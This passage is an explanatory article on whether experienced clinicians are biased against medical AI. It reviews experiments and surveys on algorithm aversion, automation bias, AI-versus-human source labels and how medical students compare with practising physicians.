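# How Novice and Experienced Clinicians Judge Medical AI, and What This Means for Testing AI Explanations

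## What does it mean to be biased for or against medical AI?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as a likely diagnosis or a drug dose. Much of the newer software relies on machine learning, in which a model learns patterns from past cases instead of following rules that people wrote. To find out whether clinicians will use such advice well, researchers show it to doctors, nurses and students and record what they think of it and what they do with it. In several of these studies, the more experienced participants rated AI advice lower than novices did, or followed it less. Other studies found no difference, or the reverse. Lower ratings may sometimes reflect prejudice, but they can also be accurate judgments of the tool.

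Suppose an emergency doctor is checking a breathless patient's chest X-ray for a pneumothorax, which is air that has leaked between the lung and the chest wall and can collapse the lung. Next to the X-ray, the software shows a second copy with a coloured patch (a heat map) over the top of one lung, the label "pneumothorax" and a likelihood of 87%. The doctor can accept this result or overrule it.

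Ho, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs*, tested a commercial product of this kind with 18 readers at a hospital in Taiwan. Without the software, only the board-certified radiologists were sure that one film showed a pneumothorax, and junior radiographers (the staff who take the X-rays) missed it. With the software, every group was confident it was there. Another film had a skin fold that mimicked a pneumothorax, and some junior radiographers still reported one with the software's help.

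The heat map is an example of an AI explanation, meaning information that accompanies an AI output to indicate the reasons for it. The main kinds are:

- A heat map colours the parts of an image that counted most towards the output.
- Feature weights give each piece of patient data a score for how far it pushed the prediction up or down.
- A counterfactual gives a change to the data that would alter the prediction, such as a lower heart rate and a higher blood pressure that would take the patient out of the high-risk group.
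- A rule lists conditions that are enough to produce the prediction, such as a heart rate above 92 together with a raised lactate level.
- Similar cases are past patients who resemble this one, with their diagnoses or outcomes.
- Text is a written account of the finding, much like a radiologist's report.

The descriptions of feature weights, counterfactuals and rules are based on *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (2026), in which Brown, Oguss and colleagues showed all three to 39 nurses and physicians.

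An explanation can misrepresent how a model reached its diagnosis even when the diagnosis is correct. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) makes this point about heat maps, which can raise a user's confidence even when they are unfaithful to the model. So clinicians' approval of an explanation is weak evidence that it helps them. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026), 88% of the 33 physicians surveyed agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. Across the kinds of explanation in the survey, half of the participants also trusted false AI diagnoses.

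### Attitudes, actions and performance

In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies and sorted the outcomes measured into three types. Attitudes are what clinicians report about the AI, such as whether they trust it, find it useful or feel they understand it. Actions are what they do with its advice, such as agreeing with it or changing a diagnosis after seeing it. Performance is how well they do the task with the AI, usually measured as the percentage of correct decisions and ideally compared with how well they do without it. Of the 45 studies, 33 measured performance, 20 measured attitudes and 18 measured actions. Only 5 measured all three, which matters because one clinician can score very differently on each.

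Suppose two radiologists each read 20 X-rays for pneumothorax, first alone and then with advice from an AI that is right on 16 films and wrong on 4. Alone, each radiologist gets 13 of those 16 films right and 2 of those 4, for a total of 15. One rates her trust in the AI at 2 out of 7, and the other gives it a 6. For each of them, the AI's advice differs from their own reading on five films. The sceptical radiologist changes her answer on the three where the AI is right and keeps it on the two where the AI is wrong, so she finishes with 18 correct. The trusting radiologist adopts the AI's answer on all five and finishes with 16.

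The sceptic has the lower opinion of the AI but benefits more from it. On those five films she shows appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers who used only the questionnaire would have concluded that she was the biased one.

Real clinicians are less clear-cut than this, but how they rate AI can still differ from how much they follow it. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive care doctors set doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients described on a screen. Doctors who had expressed more enthusiasm for AI beforehand did not prescribe significantly closer to the AI's dose (the correlations were about −0.08 for both treatments). Doctors who found the explanations useful did not follow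 the explained advice more closely either. The explanations were simple feature weights, and a richer kind might have had a different effect. Similarly, *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) found that radiologists rated advice lower when it was labelled as coming from AI but relied on it no less.

### Algorithm aversion and automation bias

Algorithm aversion means giving advice less weight than its quality warrants because it comes from an algorithm. A doctor who discounts a poor tool is not averse in this sense, and neither is one who discounts every second opinion, whether from a colleague or a machine.

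Automation bias is the opposite error, which is accepting a machine's wrong advice when proper checking would have led one to reject it. In the example, the trusting radiologist gave up two correct readings because the AI disagreed, which looks like automation bias. The sceptic also agreed with the AI on two films where it was wrong, but she had misread them before she saw any advice, so the advice cannot have caused her mistakes. This difference matters when reading published figures, because the rate at which clinicians agree with incorrect AI advice can include errors they would have made anyway. Jackson and colleagues found two studies that called this rate "overreliance" or "automation bias".

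People also follow wrong advice from other people. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, each physician received wrong advice on two of eight chest X-rays. About 28% of the radiologists, and 42% of the physicians from internal and emergency medicine, gave a wrong diagnosis both times. Diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly between advice labeled as coming from an AI and advice labeled as coming from a human radiologist. Some apparent automation bias may therefore be a tendency to follow advice regardless of its source.

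A low trust score alone does not establish algorithm aversion or automation bias. Identifying aversion requires knowing how good the tool is and whether clinicians would have trusted the same advice more from a person. The score may depend more on the patient than on the software. In a 2026 survey of 57 acute-care clinicians, *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 75% expressed trust in AI for stable ward patients, but only 44% of the same respondents did for critically ill patients in intensive care. Being more cautious when a mistake could do more harm is not obviously bias. Low trust also does not prevent automation bias, since a doctor who distrusts AI in general can still accept a wrong diagnosis from it at the end of a long shift.

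The suspicion that people undervalue algorithms is much older than medical AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared how well statistical formulas and human judges predicted outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, and the formulas did better. A 2000 meta-analysis of 136 studies found that formulas had an average advantage of about 10%. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) recounted this history and asked why people so often choose the human forecaster anyway. They concluded that people quickly lose confidence in an algorithm once they have seen it make mistakes.

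In the first of their five studies, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done. First, some participants saw 15 of a statistical model's predictions alongside the true results. Others made 15 predictions themselves and learned the results, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether a cash bonus for the next ten predictions would depend on the model's answers or their own.

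The model predicted more accurately than the human forecasters in all five studies. Human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's on the student task, and 90–97% more on a task about airline passenger numbers. Yet people who had seen the model perform chose it less often than people who had not, even though 83% of the participants who saw both sets of predictions had seen the model beat the human. Seeing the model err reduced confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing a human make larger errors reduced confidence in the human in only one.

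These experiments could show aversion rather than just doubt, because Dietvorst and colleagues knew that the model was better and that choosing the human cost money. A clinician seldom knows so clearly how accurate a tool is on her own patients. The participants were also mostly young adults in a university laboratory and online workers, with no professional stake in the task, and they had to use all of the model's answers or none. The paper cites an earlier experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), in which people with expertise in the subject relied less on an algorithm's forecasts and did worse as a result. The aversion is also not universal. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, replied that tests of people's mistrust of algorithms had given mixed results, and argued that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's.

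### How far advice moves a decision

When a decision is a number, such as a dose, researchers can measure reliance by degrees. The usual measure is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, as a fraction of the distance between them:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Say a doctor first chooses 10 mg of a drug, the software recommends 20 mg, and she settles on 13 mg. The weight of advice is (13 − 10) ÷ (20 − 10) = 0.3, so she moved 30% of the way to the recommendation. A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it in full. If the advice equals her first estimate, the formula divides by zero and the measure is undefined.

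The weight measures only how far the doctor moved toward the AI's recommendation. If the best dose for this patient was 12 mg, she was right to hold back, because accepting the recommendation in full would have given the patient far too much. If the best dose was 20 mg, her dose was 7 mg too low. The weight is 0.3 in both cases, so we cannot tell from a low average alone whether senior doctors are stubborn or well calibrated.

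The measure also requires an estimate made before the advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) describes a simulation in which doctors set a dose, saw the AI's suggestion and could then revise. They changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials (46%). Nagendran and colleagues instead measured how far each doctor's dose was from the AI's, with no earlier estimate from that doctor for the same patient. This is a reasonable measure of agreement, but it can't distinguish doctors who changed their dose to match the AI's from those who would have chosen that dose anyway.

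### What counts as experience

"Experience" also needs a careful definition, because it can mean years in practice, grade (such as resident or consultant), specialty, or skill at the task in question. A cardiologist with 30 years of practice may be worse at finding a small pneumothorax than a fourth-year radiology resident. It therefore helps to distinguish three terms. A novice is a student or early trainee, an experienced clinician is a qualified professional with years of practice, and a task expert is someone with training in the specific task, however long they have practised. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 34 looked at expertise, but each used its own definition of an expert, typically based on years or level of training.

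In the pneumothorax study, formal training in reading images was only loosely related to accuracy. Ho and colleagues scored readers by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen X-ray with a pneumothorax a higher suspicion rating than one without; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Without AI, radiographers with more than five years of experience scored 0.840, fourth-year radiology residents 0.850, first- and second-year radiology residents 0.777, and doctors in general postgraduate training 0.711. Each group had only three readers, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the senior radiographers clearly did about as well as people with more formal training in reading images.

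Years of experience are also a poor stand-in for skill at the task, and the two can relate differently to accuracy within one dataset. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, analysed diagnoses by 222 physicians, all of whom received correct advice. Being a radiologist roughly doubled the odds of a correct diagnosis (an odds ratio of 2.2). With specialty and several attitudes held constant, years of professional experience made no detectable difference. Years are still of some use as a measure, since radiologists with more experience were more accurate in the group's 2021 experiment.

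### How many physicians use AI

Clinicians' opinions of AI now rest on more first-hand use than they did when many of these experiments took place. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February of that year. Its headline figure of 81%, up from 38% in 2023, covers "any awareness or use" of AI and includes 9% who were unsure which tools their practice had, while 72% reported using at least one named kind of tool.

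Later counts are consistent with this. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (October 2026) reports on usage records from OpenEvidence, a clinical information platform that had 703,265 active users among US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners in June 2026. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) covers a November survey by the company Doximity in which more than half of physicians said they use AI daily.

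Most of this use differs from what researchers have tested. In the review by Jackson and colleagues, 36 of the 45 studies were about diagnosis. In the American Medical Association survey, 17% of physicians used AI to assist with diagnosis, while 39% used it to summarise research and standards of care.

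## Do experts rate the same advice lower when it is labelled as AI?

If a radiologist gives an AI's reading of an X-ray 3 out of 7, she may be prejudiced against AI, or the reading may only deserve a 3. A source-label experiment separates these possibilities. Researchers show every participant the same advice, but tell a randomly chosen group that it came from an AI and the rest that it came from a person. The two groups should then have about the same skill and the same mix of opinions about AI, so any difference in ratings that is too large to be chance must come from the label.

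Other designs leave more doubt about the effect of the label. When researchers compare real AI advice with real advice from colleagues, the two differ in accuracy, length and tone as well as in source. When they compare doctors who have AI advice with doctors who have none, they also change the task. Gaube and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that checking a suggestion is mentally different from working out a diagnosis alone.

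Asking clinicians to guess the source does not solve the problem either. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed psychologists and psychotherapists rated psychological advice without knowing who had written it. They could not tell the AI's advice from the experts', yet about 94% preferred whichever advice they believed an expert had written. They may have marked advice down because they suspected an AI wrote it, or they may have liked an answer first and then assumed an expert wrote it. Assigning labels at random rules out the second explanation, because participants' opinion of the advice can't affect which label they see.

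Rating advice lower when it is labelled as AI is not necessarily a bias, because a doctor who knows nothing else about two advisers has good reason to prefer an experienced colleague to unfamiliar software. To remove that reason, researchers have to tell participants that the two sources are equally accurate, and the participants have to believe it. Researchers also need a third group, who see the advice with no label, to tell whether "AI" lowered the ratings or "experienced doctor" raised them.

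To answer this question, a study also has to label the advice itself. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues randomly assigned 276 practising clinicians to read one of three short descriptions of a physician and then rate that physician. The physician used no generative AI, used it as the main tool for a decision, or used it to verify one. The ratings measure what clinicians think of colleagues who use AI, and someone could think poorly of such a colleague while respecting the AI's advice.

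### The chest X-ray experiment

The main evidence on how source labels affect clinicians comes from a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine by emailing staff and residents at hospitals in the United States and Canada. The internal and emergency medicine physicians often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them, so the radiologists count as the task experts here.

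Each participant reviewed eight cases online. Each case had a chest X-ray, a short clinical history, and advice consisting of findings and a main diagnosis. Human experts wrote all the advice. For each participant, six randomly chosen cases came with correct advice and the other two with incorrect advice, which included plausible findings to support the wrong diagnosis. The researchers used more correct advice because they expected any system in real use to be right most of the time. Six radiologists who had not chosen the cases checked that both the correct and the incorrect advice were believable.

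Some participants read that the advice came from "CHEST-AI", a well-trained deep-learning model, and others that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Both sources were described as performing "on par with experts in the field", so that participants would have no good reason to prefer the doctor. Each participant saw only one source throughout, because people who saw both might have adjusted their ratings to fit their views on AI.

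For every case, participants answered four questions on a scale from 1 to 7: how much they agreed with the findings, how useful the findings were, how much they trusted the source, and whether they would consult it in future. The researchers combined the answers into a single rating of the advice. Participants also accepted or rejected the suggested diagnosis, and gave an alternative if they rejected it.

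The table shows how much the label and the correctness of the advice changed that rating. Standard errors, in parentheses, indicate how much an estimate would typically vary between samples of physicians. Gaube and colleagues reported the figures for each group, and the last column is a rough calculation from those figures.

| Effect on the rating, in points | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians | Difference between the groups |
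|---|---|---|---|
| Human label instead of AI label | 0.53 (0.15) | 0.22 (0.16) | 0.31 (0.22) |
| Incorrect advice instead of correct | −1.00 (0.12) | −0.40 (0.12) | −0.60 (0.17) |

Radiologists rated the advice about half a point higher when they thought Dr. Johnson had written it than when they thought it came from an AI. A gap that large would be very unlikely if the label had no effect (p = 0.001). Among the internal and emergency medicine physicians, the gap was smaller, and chance could explain it (p = 0.165). Adjusting for gender, years of practice, attitude to AI and several other traits did not change the pattern.

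The size of the label gap did not detectably depend on whether the advice was right in either group. So there is no sign that the radiologists took the AI label as a prompt to look harder for mistakes, which should have led them to mark down CHEST-AI's wrong advice much more than its right advice.

Two of the four questions were about the source and only two about the findings, so a radiologist might rate CHEST-AI lower overall while judging its findings just as good as Dr. Johnson's. She might also reasonably prefer to consult Dr. Johnson in future because she could ask a colleague follow-up questions. Gaube and colleagues note that automated advice usually doesn't allow this kind of conversation. The half-point gap is therefore good evidence that the label mattered, but weaker evidence that radiologists thought less of the same findings.

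### Did the label change the diagnoses?

The label did not significantly change diagnostic accuracy in either group, but the correctness of the advice did. Radiologists performed about 40% better with correct advice than with incorrect advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. Only 28% of radiologists and 17% of the other physicians rejected both pieces of incorrect advice.

Gaube and colleagues scored a diagnosis as accurate if the participant accepted correct advice or rejected incorrect advice. A doctor who rejected a wrong diagnosis and then named another wrong one still scored a point. The score therefore measures appropriate reliance on advice, which suits the question of whether physicians treat the two sources differently.

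The result also doesn't prove that the label had no effect on decisions, although it does rule out a dramatic change in behaviour. In both groups, the estimated effect on the odds of a correct diagnosis was compatible with anything from no difference to a nearly twofold difference between the labels. Among the internal and emergency physicians, the effect came fairly close to significance (p = 0.081).

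Still, the radiologists' lower ratings had no detectable effect on their decisions. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the gap in opinion may have been too small to affect a diagnosis, or that the ratings may not have reflected what the physicians thought. Some participants may also have given the answers they felt a physician ought to give, in which case the ratings exaggerate the prejudice against AI advice.

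### Do the two groups really differ?

The abstract of the 2021 paper reports that radiologists rated AI-labelled advice lower, and that "physicians with less task-expertise did not." Concluding that expertise makes physicians more biased against AI would require evidence that the rating gap was larger among radiologists than among the other physicians. A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other don't provide that evidence.

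For example, suppose two groups have the same true gap of 0.4 points, but by chance the estimate comes out a little high in one group and a little low in the other. The first result can then be statistically significant and the second not, even though the groups don't differ. In the actual experiment, the 95% confidence interval for the internal and emergency physicians ran from about −0.09 to 0.53, and the radiologists' estimate was at the upper end of that range.

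The direct comparison is simple to approximate:

difference between the gaps = 0.53 − 0.22 = 0.31

standard error of the difference = √(0.15² + 0.16²) ≈ 0.22

z = 0.31 ÷ 0.22 ≈ 1.4, which gives p ≈ 0.16

If the label affected both groups equally, a difference at least this large would turn up in about one experiment in six. The 95% interval for the difference is about −0.12 to 0.74 points. The better guess is still that radiologists are more sensitive to the label, but the experiment does not establish this.

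The calculation treats the two models as independent, which is reasonable for the participants because nobody was in both groups. But both groups judged the same eight cases, so any peculiarity of those cases could have affected both estimates. A proper test would fit one model to all 265 physicians and estimate whether the effect of the label depends on specialty. Gaube and colleagues registered separate analyses for the two groups before the study began, so they did not choose this approach to get a striking result. They have made their materials public, so other researchers could run the combined test.

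In the second row of the table, radiologists lowered their ratings by a full point when the advice was wrong, and the other physicians by only 0.4. By the same check, this difference of 0.60 (standard error about 0.17) is too large to attribute to chance (p < 0.001). So the experiment's evidence that task experts are better at recognising bad advice is much stronger than its evidence that they are more averse to AI.

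These two differences may be connected. The label changed the radiologists' ratings about half as much as an error in the advice did (0.53 against 1.00). The proportion was almost the same for the other physicians (0.22 against 0.40), although that estimate is very imprecise. Perhaps people who are sure of their own reading use more of the rating scale, so anything they react to, including the label, changes their ratings more. The radiologists' half-point difference would then mostly reflect how firmly they express opinions about X-rays rather than a special dislike of AI.

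These results also don't show the effect of seniority. The radiologists had an average of 7.2 years of experience, compared with 3.8 for the internal medicine physicians and 6.0 for the emergency physicians. About 72% of all participants were between 25 and 34 years old, so many of the "experts" were near the start of their careers. The 2021 paper adjusts its results for years of practice but doesn't report whether the label gap grows with years of practice, so we can't tell whether senior radiologists rated CHEST-AI's advice lower than junior ones did.

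### Second opinions and blind ratings

In the X-ray experiment, physicians saw the advice together with the case. Gaube and colleagues point out that in ordinary practice, physicians usually look at the case first and then ask a colleague. Cabitza (2019) considered prejudice in that usual order in *Biases Affecting Human Decision Making in AI-Supported Second Opinion Settings*, using a survey that two cardiologists helped design and distribute.

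The order matters because a doctor who has already made a diagnosis has a reason to defend it. If she then dismisses an AI that disagrees with her, she may distrust machines, or she may be confident enough in her own reading that she would have dismissed a colleague too. Showing the same second opinion under a human label would separate these explanations, as it does in the X-ray experiment.

A different approach is to tell some physicians the source and hide it from others. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, collected 150 questions patients had posted on HealthTap, an online health platform. Each question had one reply from a doctor on the platform and one from GPT-3, an early large language model.

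Three physicians rated all the replies knowing which were the AI's. Six other physicians from the same institutions rated them blind. Each of the six saw one reply to every question, half from doctors and half from GPT-3. The physicians rated the replies for accuracy, completeness and strength, meaning how definite the advice was.

The physicians who did not know the source rated the two kinds of reply about equally, with no significant difference on any of the three measures. Those who knew the source gave the AI's replies significantly lower scores on all three. Shekar and colleagues also tested directly whether the gap between AI and doctor scores depended on knowing the source, a test missing from the X-ray paper. They found that it did for accuracy (p ≈ 0.0000001) and completeness (p ≈ 0.001), and concluded that the experts were biased against AI.

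The tiny p-values make this look more certain than it is. For each group of raters, the analysis treated the 300 scored replies (150 from the AI and 150 from doctors) as the sample. But only nine physicians gave the scores, and only three of them were in the group that knew the source. With so few raters, one or two can create the whole effect. Suppose one of the three strongly dislikes vague, cautious answers, and GPT-3 writes more of them than doctors do. She would give the AI lower marks even if nobody had told her the source, and the result would look like prejudice. Adding more questions would make the p-value smaller without making this explanation less likely.

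The researchers also did not assign the physicians to the two groups at random, and the groups had slightly different tasks. The three physicians who knew the source first rated the AI's replies in an earlier stage of the project, to establish which were accurate, and rated the doctors' replies later. Their questionnaire was headed as a request for experts to validate AI-generated responses. A physician asked to find errors in an AI's work will probably read it more strictly than a colleague's, and most people would want her to. The result is consistent with bias against AI, but this difference in purpose could also explain it.

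The comparison between blind and informed raters also cannot be used to measure the effect of expertise, because all nine raters were physicians. Studies of people with no medical training offer a point of comparison. In a separate, properly randomised experiment, Shekar and colleagues showed replies to 100 people recruited online and told them that the writer was a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. On most questions the label made little difference. But participants rated accurate AI-written replies as more trustworthy when they believed a doctor had written them (4.55 out of 5, against 4.10 for each of the other labels). *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) also found lower ratings for advice with an AI label, in two larger experiments with 2,280 members of the public.

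People with no expertise to protect can also rate medical advice lower when it is labelled as AI, so the radiologists' half-point gap seems less likely to be specific to experts. But the sizes of the two groups' gaps are hard to compare, because members of the public read general health advice, radiologists read X-rays, and they answered different questions on different scales.

### Internists who saw no difference

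*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), an October news report, describes a more recent randomised study of internal medicine faculty, who are physicians with posts at teaching institutions. They rated AI consultation advice as highly as advice from a human specialist, and they adopted the recommendations at nearly identical rates whichever source they believed the advice came from.

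This is weaker evidence against a label effect if the study was small. A trial with 35 participants would have about a quarter as many people as the X-ray experiment had radiologists. If ratings varied as much from person to person, the standard error would double to about 0.30, and the trial would miss a real half-point gap like the radiologists' among internists more than half of the time. A finding of "no difference" is convincing only if the confidence interval excludes any difference large enough to matter.

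But the two studies may not disagree. Reading X-rays is the radiologist's own job, while a physician usually asks for a consultation because the problem lies outside her specialty. The internists in the 2026 study were probably experienced clinicians but not experts on the questions they were asking. Their closest match in the X-ray experiment is the internal and emergency physicians, who also showed no significant gap.

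If this is right, whether a clinician is trained to judge the advice for herself matters more than how many years she has practised. Gaube and colleagues mention earlier research that fits this idea, in which people with a lot of expertise in the subject had a weaker preference for algorithmic advice. But their own experiment did not clearly show a difference between the specialties, so there may be no difference to explain.

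The date is another plausible reason. The X-ray experiment appeared in February 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT was released, when few of its participants could have had much practice with AI at work. By early 2026, most US physicians were using AI professionally. In the American Medical Association's survey, more than three quarters said AI gives them an advantage in caring for patients, up from 65% in 2023. Physicians could have lost a prejudice against AI as they became familiar with it, or they could have had reasonable doubts that eased as the tools improved.

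Timing might also explain the ratings of GPT-3's replies. According to DHInsights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025), a journal published the study in May 2025, but the model was several generations old by then. Physicians who knew they were reading an AI's answers had good reason to expect mistakes. In the initial ratings, physicians judged only 56% of GPT-3's replies to be highly accurate. Repeating the X-ray experiment today with the same cases and the same two labels would show fairly directly how much timing matters.

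Ratings may also depend on the kind of AI that the label brings to mind. "CHEST-AI" suggests a program that classifies images, and radiologists may remember false alarms from using such programs. Internists reading advice on a consultation may think instead of language models, since the advice is written in prose and by 2026 many physicians regularly used these models to summarise research. If so, a label experiment measures the reputation of a particular type of software as much as an attitude to machines in general.

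The choice of human adviser seems a less promising explanation. Dr. Johnson was the radiologists' peer, whereas a specialist consultant knows more about the problem than an internist, who would normally expect to follow the consultant's advice. The human label should therefore have helped more in the 2026 study than in the X-ray experiment, but it apparently helped less. The choice of adviser could still matter if the radiologists were showing loyalty to a member of their own profession. Loyalty would have raised Dr. Johnson's score without lowering CHEST-AI's, and the gap between the scores would look the same.

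## Are students more favourable to medical AI than practising clinicians?

The X-ray experiment included only qualified physicians, so it can't show whether students think better of medical AI than clinicians do. Most of the evidence comes from surveys, and it conflicts. In some, students or junior staff had a higher opinion of AI than their seniors did, while in others students felt more threatened by AI and resisted it more. Students and clinicians gave almost identical answers when researchers asked what practical benefits they expected from AI.

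### Where the claim about experience comes from

The claim that experienced healthcare professionals are more biased against medical AI than students has no obvious source. The closest experimental result is from the X-ray study, where Gaube and colleagues reported "algorithmic aversion in experts"; the experts were radiologists.

A result like this can change as later papers repeat it. Weber, Wyszynski and colleagues (2024), in *How do medical professionals make sense (or not) of AI?*, write that "highly experienced medical professionals" rate AI advice as worse than human advice, whatever its quality. They cite earlier work for this, and their description closely matches the X-ray experiment. But the radiologists in that experiment differed from the other physicians mainly in their training in reading X-rays, not in how long they had practised. Someone who read only the later description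 could easily think the experiment compared senior consultants with students, when it included no students and few people that senior.

The difference matters for research on AI explanations because researchers sometimes recruit students in place of clinicians. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) tested explanations of a cancer-risk calculator on 94 members of the public and 69 UK medical students, with the students standing in for healthcare practitioners. The researchers say it is not obvious how well the findings generalise to experienced clinicians, but they do not suggest that those clinicians would be more biased than the students.

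Rago and colleagues also asked participants beforehand how happy they would be to trust the predictions of AI models in healthcare, from 0 to 10. The students averaged 5.20 and the public 4.78, a difference that could be due to chance. These students were therefore roughly neutral about medical AI.

Even a large gap between students and clinicians in a survey would not show that either group was biased. Respondents usually have to imagine the AI, so there is no accuracy to compare their opinions with. A student and a consultant may also imagine different tools.

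### Surveys in which juniors were more positive

The clearest support for the claim comes from *Prepared Or Unprepared?* (2026), a survey of 761 people in the Nigerian health workforce. Staff with less than 10 years' experience averaged 3.82 for their attitude to adopting AI, compared with 3.34 for staff with more than 20 years (p < 0.001). The gap between physicians (3.78) and administrative staff (3.21) was slightly larger, so occupation seemed to matter at least as much as experience. If the longest-serving respondents included more administrators, occupation would explain part of the apparent effect of experience.

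In *Physician Confidence in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 survey, Oh and colleagues compared medical students with physicians licensed for less than 10 years, 10 to 20 years, or more than 20 years. Experience made no significant difference on three of the five questions. All three physician groups scored higher than the students on a question about awareness of AI.

On the remaining question, whether AI is superior at diagnosis, students rated AI higher than physicians with 10 or more years of experience did, as the claim predicts. But so did physicians with less than 10 years, so the split was between junior and senior doctors rather than between students and doctors. The students also had the lowest awareness of AI, so their high opinion of its diagnoses may have been less informed.

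Students who think highly of AI's diagnoses aren't necessarily willing to defer to them. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a survey at the University of Nicosia in Cyprus, in which almost 60% of medical students agreed that the physician's opinion should prevail when a physician and an AI disagree, compared with 48% of faculty. Students were also somewhat more likely to see the dehumanisation of medicine as the main drawback of AI and robotics (almost 55%, against 48%).

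Evidence on whether less experienced people follow AI advice more, rather than just view AI more favourably, is also mixed. In *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance* (2024), medical students nearer the end of their training followed AI advice less, but in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, students were the group most likely to keep a wrong diagnosis despite the AI's help.

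### Students feel more threatened by AI

In the surveys that compared students with senior clinicians, students reported more professional identity threat, the feeling that a technology endangers one's professional standing, skills or role. This may be surprising, since senior clinicians have the most standing to lose.

Jussupow, Spohrer and Heinzl (2022), in *Identity Threats as a Reason for Resistance to Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 164 medical students, on average in their eighth semester, and 42 physicians with an average of 12.6 years in the job. All of them read a description of "Sherlock", a fictional system based on IBM's Watson. In the description, doctors press a button in a patient's record to get a one-page treatment recommendation, with up to 40 pages of explanation, and Sherlock's recommendations match those of renowned tumour boards (panels of cancer specialists) 90%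 of the time. The researchers deliberately made the system sound powerful enough to be threatening.

The students were more resistant. They averaged 3.58 out of 5 on statements such as "I do not want Sherlock to change the way I make clinical decisions", and the physicians averaged 3.13. The students also felt more threatened on each of the measures used:

- Threats to professional recognition, such as losing one's status as an expert: 3.05 for students and 2.38 for physicians, out of 5.
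- Threats to professional capabilities, such as losing autonomy or control over decisions: 3.25 and 2.72, out of 5. (The article's text gives P = .80 for this gap, but its table gives .01, which is the value that fits the test statistic.)
- Self-threat, such as feeling less competent or less worthy when using Sherlock: 2.78 and 1.92, out of 6.

One student wrote that physicians "will be replaced by computers and will only fulfill an assistant job."

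The students' resistance seems linked to this sense of threat. Jussupow and colleagues modelled resistance using these threats, age, gender, familiarity with such systems and how distant people thought the technology was. Threats to capabilities strongly predicted resistance, and being a student rather than a physician no longer made a detectable difference. Students may therefore resist AI because they feel threatened, although a survey taken at one time can't show which came first.

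However, the questions about resistance don't mean quite the same thing to both groups. A physician who doesn't want Sherlock to change how she orders tests is defending a routine, while a student has little routine yet and may be thinking about the career she hoped for. The researchers also collected these answers between 2017 and 2019, when few respondents knew much about such systems.

More recent data show the same gap in identity threat. In *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions Among Medical Students*, Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 medical students and 65 clinicians in Germany between November 2024 and February 2025. The students reported more identity threat than the clinicians, by 0.69 standard deviations, or roughly half a point on a five-point scale. With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen student would report more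 threat than a randomly chosen clinician about 69% of the time.

Yet the two groups expected almost exactly the same from AI. For practical changes such as quicker diagnoses and earlier detection of problems, the students averaged 3.96 out of 5 and the clinicians 3.97. For changes in the human side of care, such as communication with patients, the averages were 3.16 and 3.12. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 0.2 points for the gap in practical expectations, so a gap like the one in the Nigerian survey would very probably have shown up.

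People who expected more from AI did not feel significantly less threatened by it. This makes sense, since a student can believe that AI will speed up diagnosis and still worry about what work will be left for her.

The threat score has a weakness, though. Of its six statements, respondents agreed most that AI will require continuous updates of medical skills (3.93 out of 5). Agreeing with this may reflect realism rather than a feeling of threat, and students have more years of updating ahead of them. The clinicians were also not especially senior. Of the 50 who reported their experience, 19 had three years or less and 18 had more than ten.

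In a Swiss survey of 170 radiologists, surgeons and students by van Hoek and colleagues, students were again more likely than radiologists to see AI as a threat (P = .04). According to *Health Care Professionals’ Concerns About Medical AI and Psychological Barriers and Strategies*, a scoping review that describes the survey, the students saw it as a threat to diagnostic radiologists. The radiologists worried more about losing turf.

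### Senior gastroenterologists who accepted AI more

Among qualified doctors, too, those with more experience can have a better opinion of AI. Schulz, Kee and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical experience and perception of risk affect the acceptance and trust*, surveyed 319 gastroenterologists and gastrointestinal surgeons in the Asia-Pacific region, all trained in colonoscopy. The survey described AI for finding bowel polyps, identifying their type, and removing them and treating any complications. For each use, the doctors rated from 1 to 7 whether they would accept the method and whether they were ready to try it.

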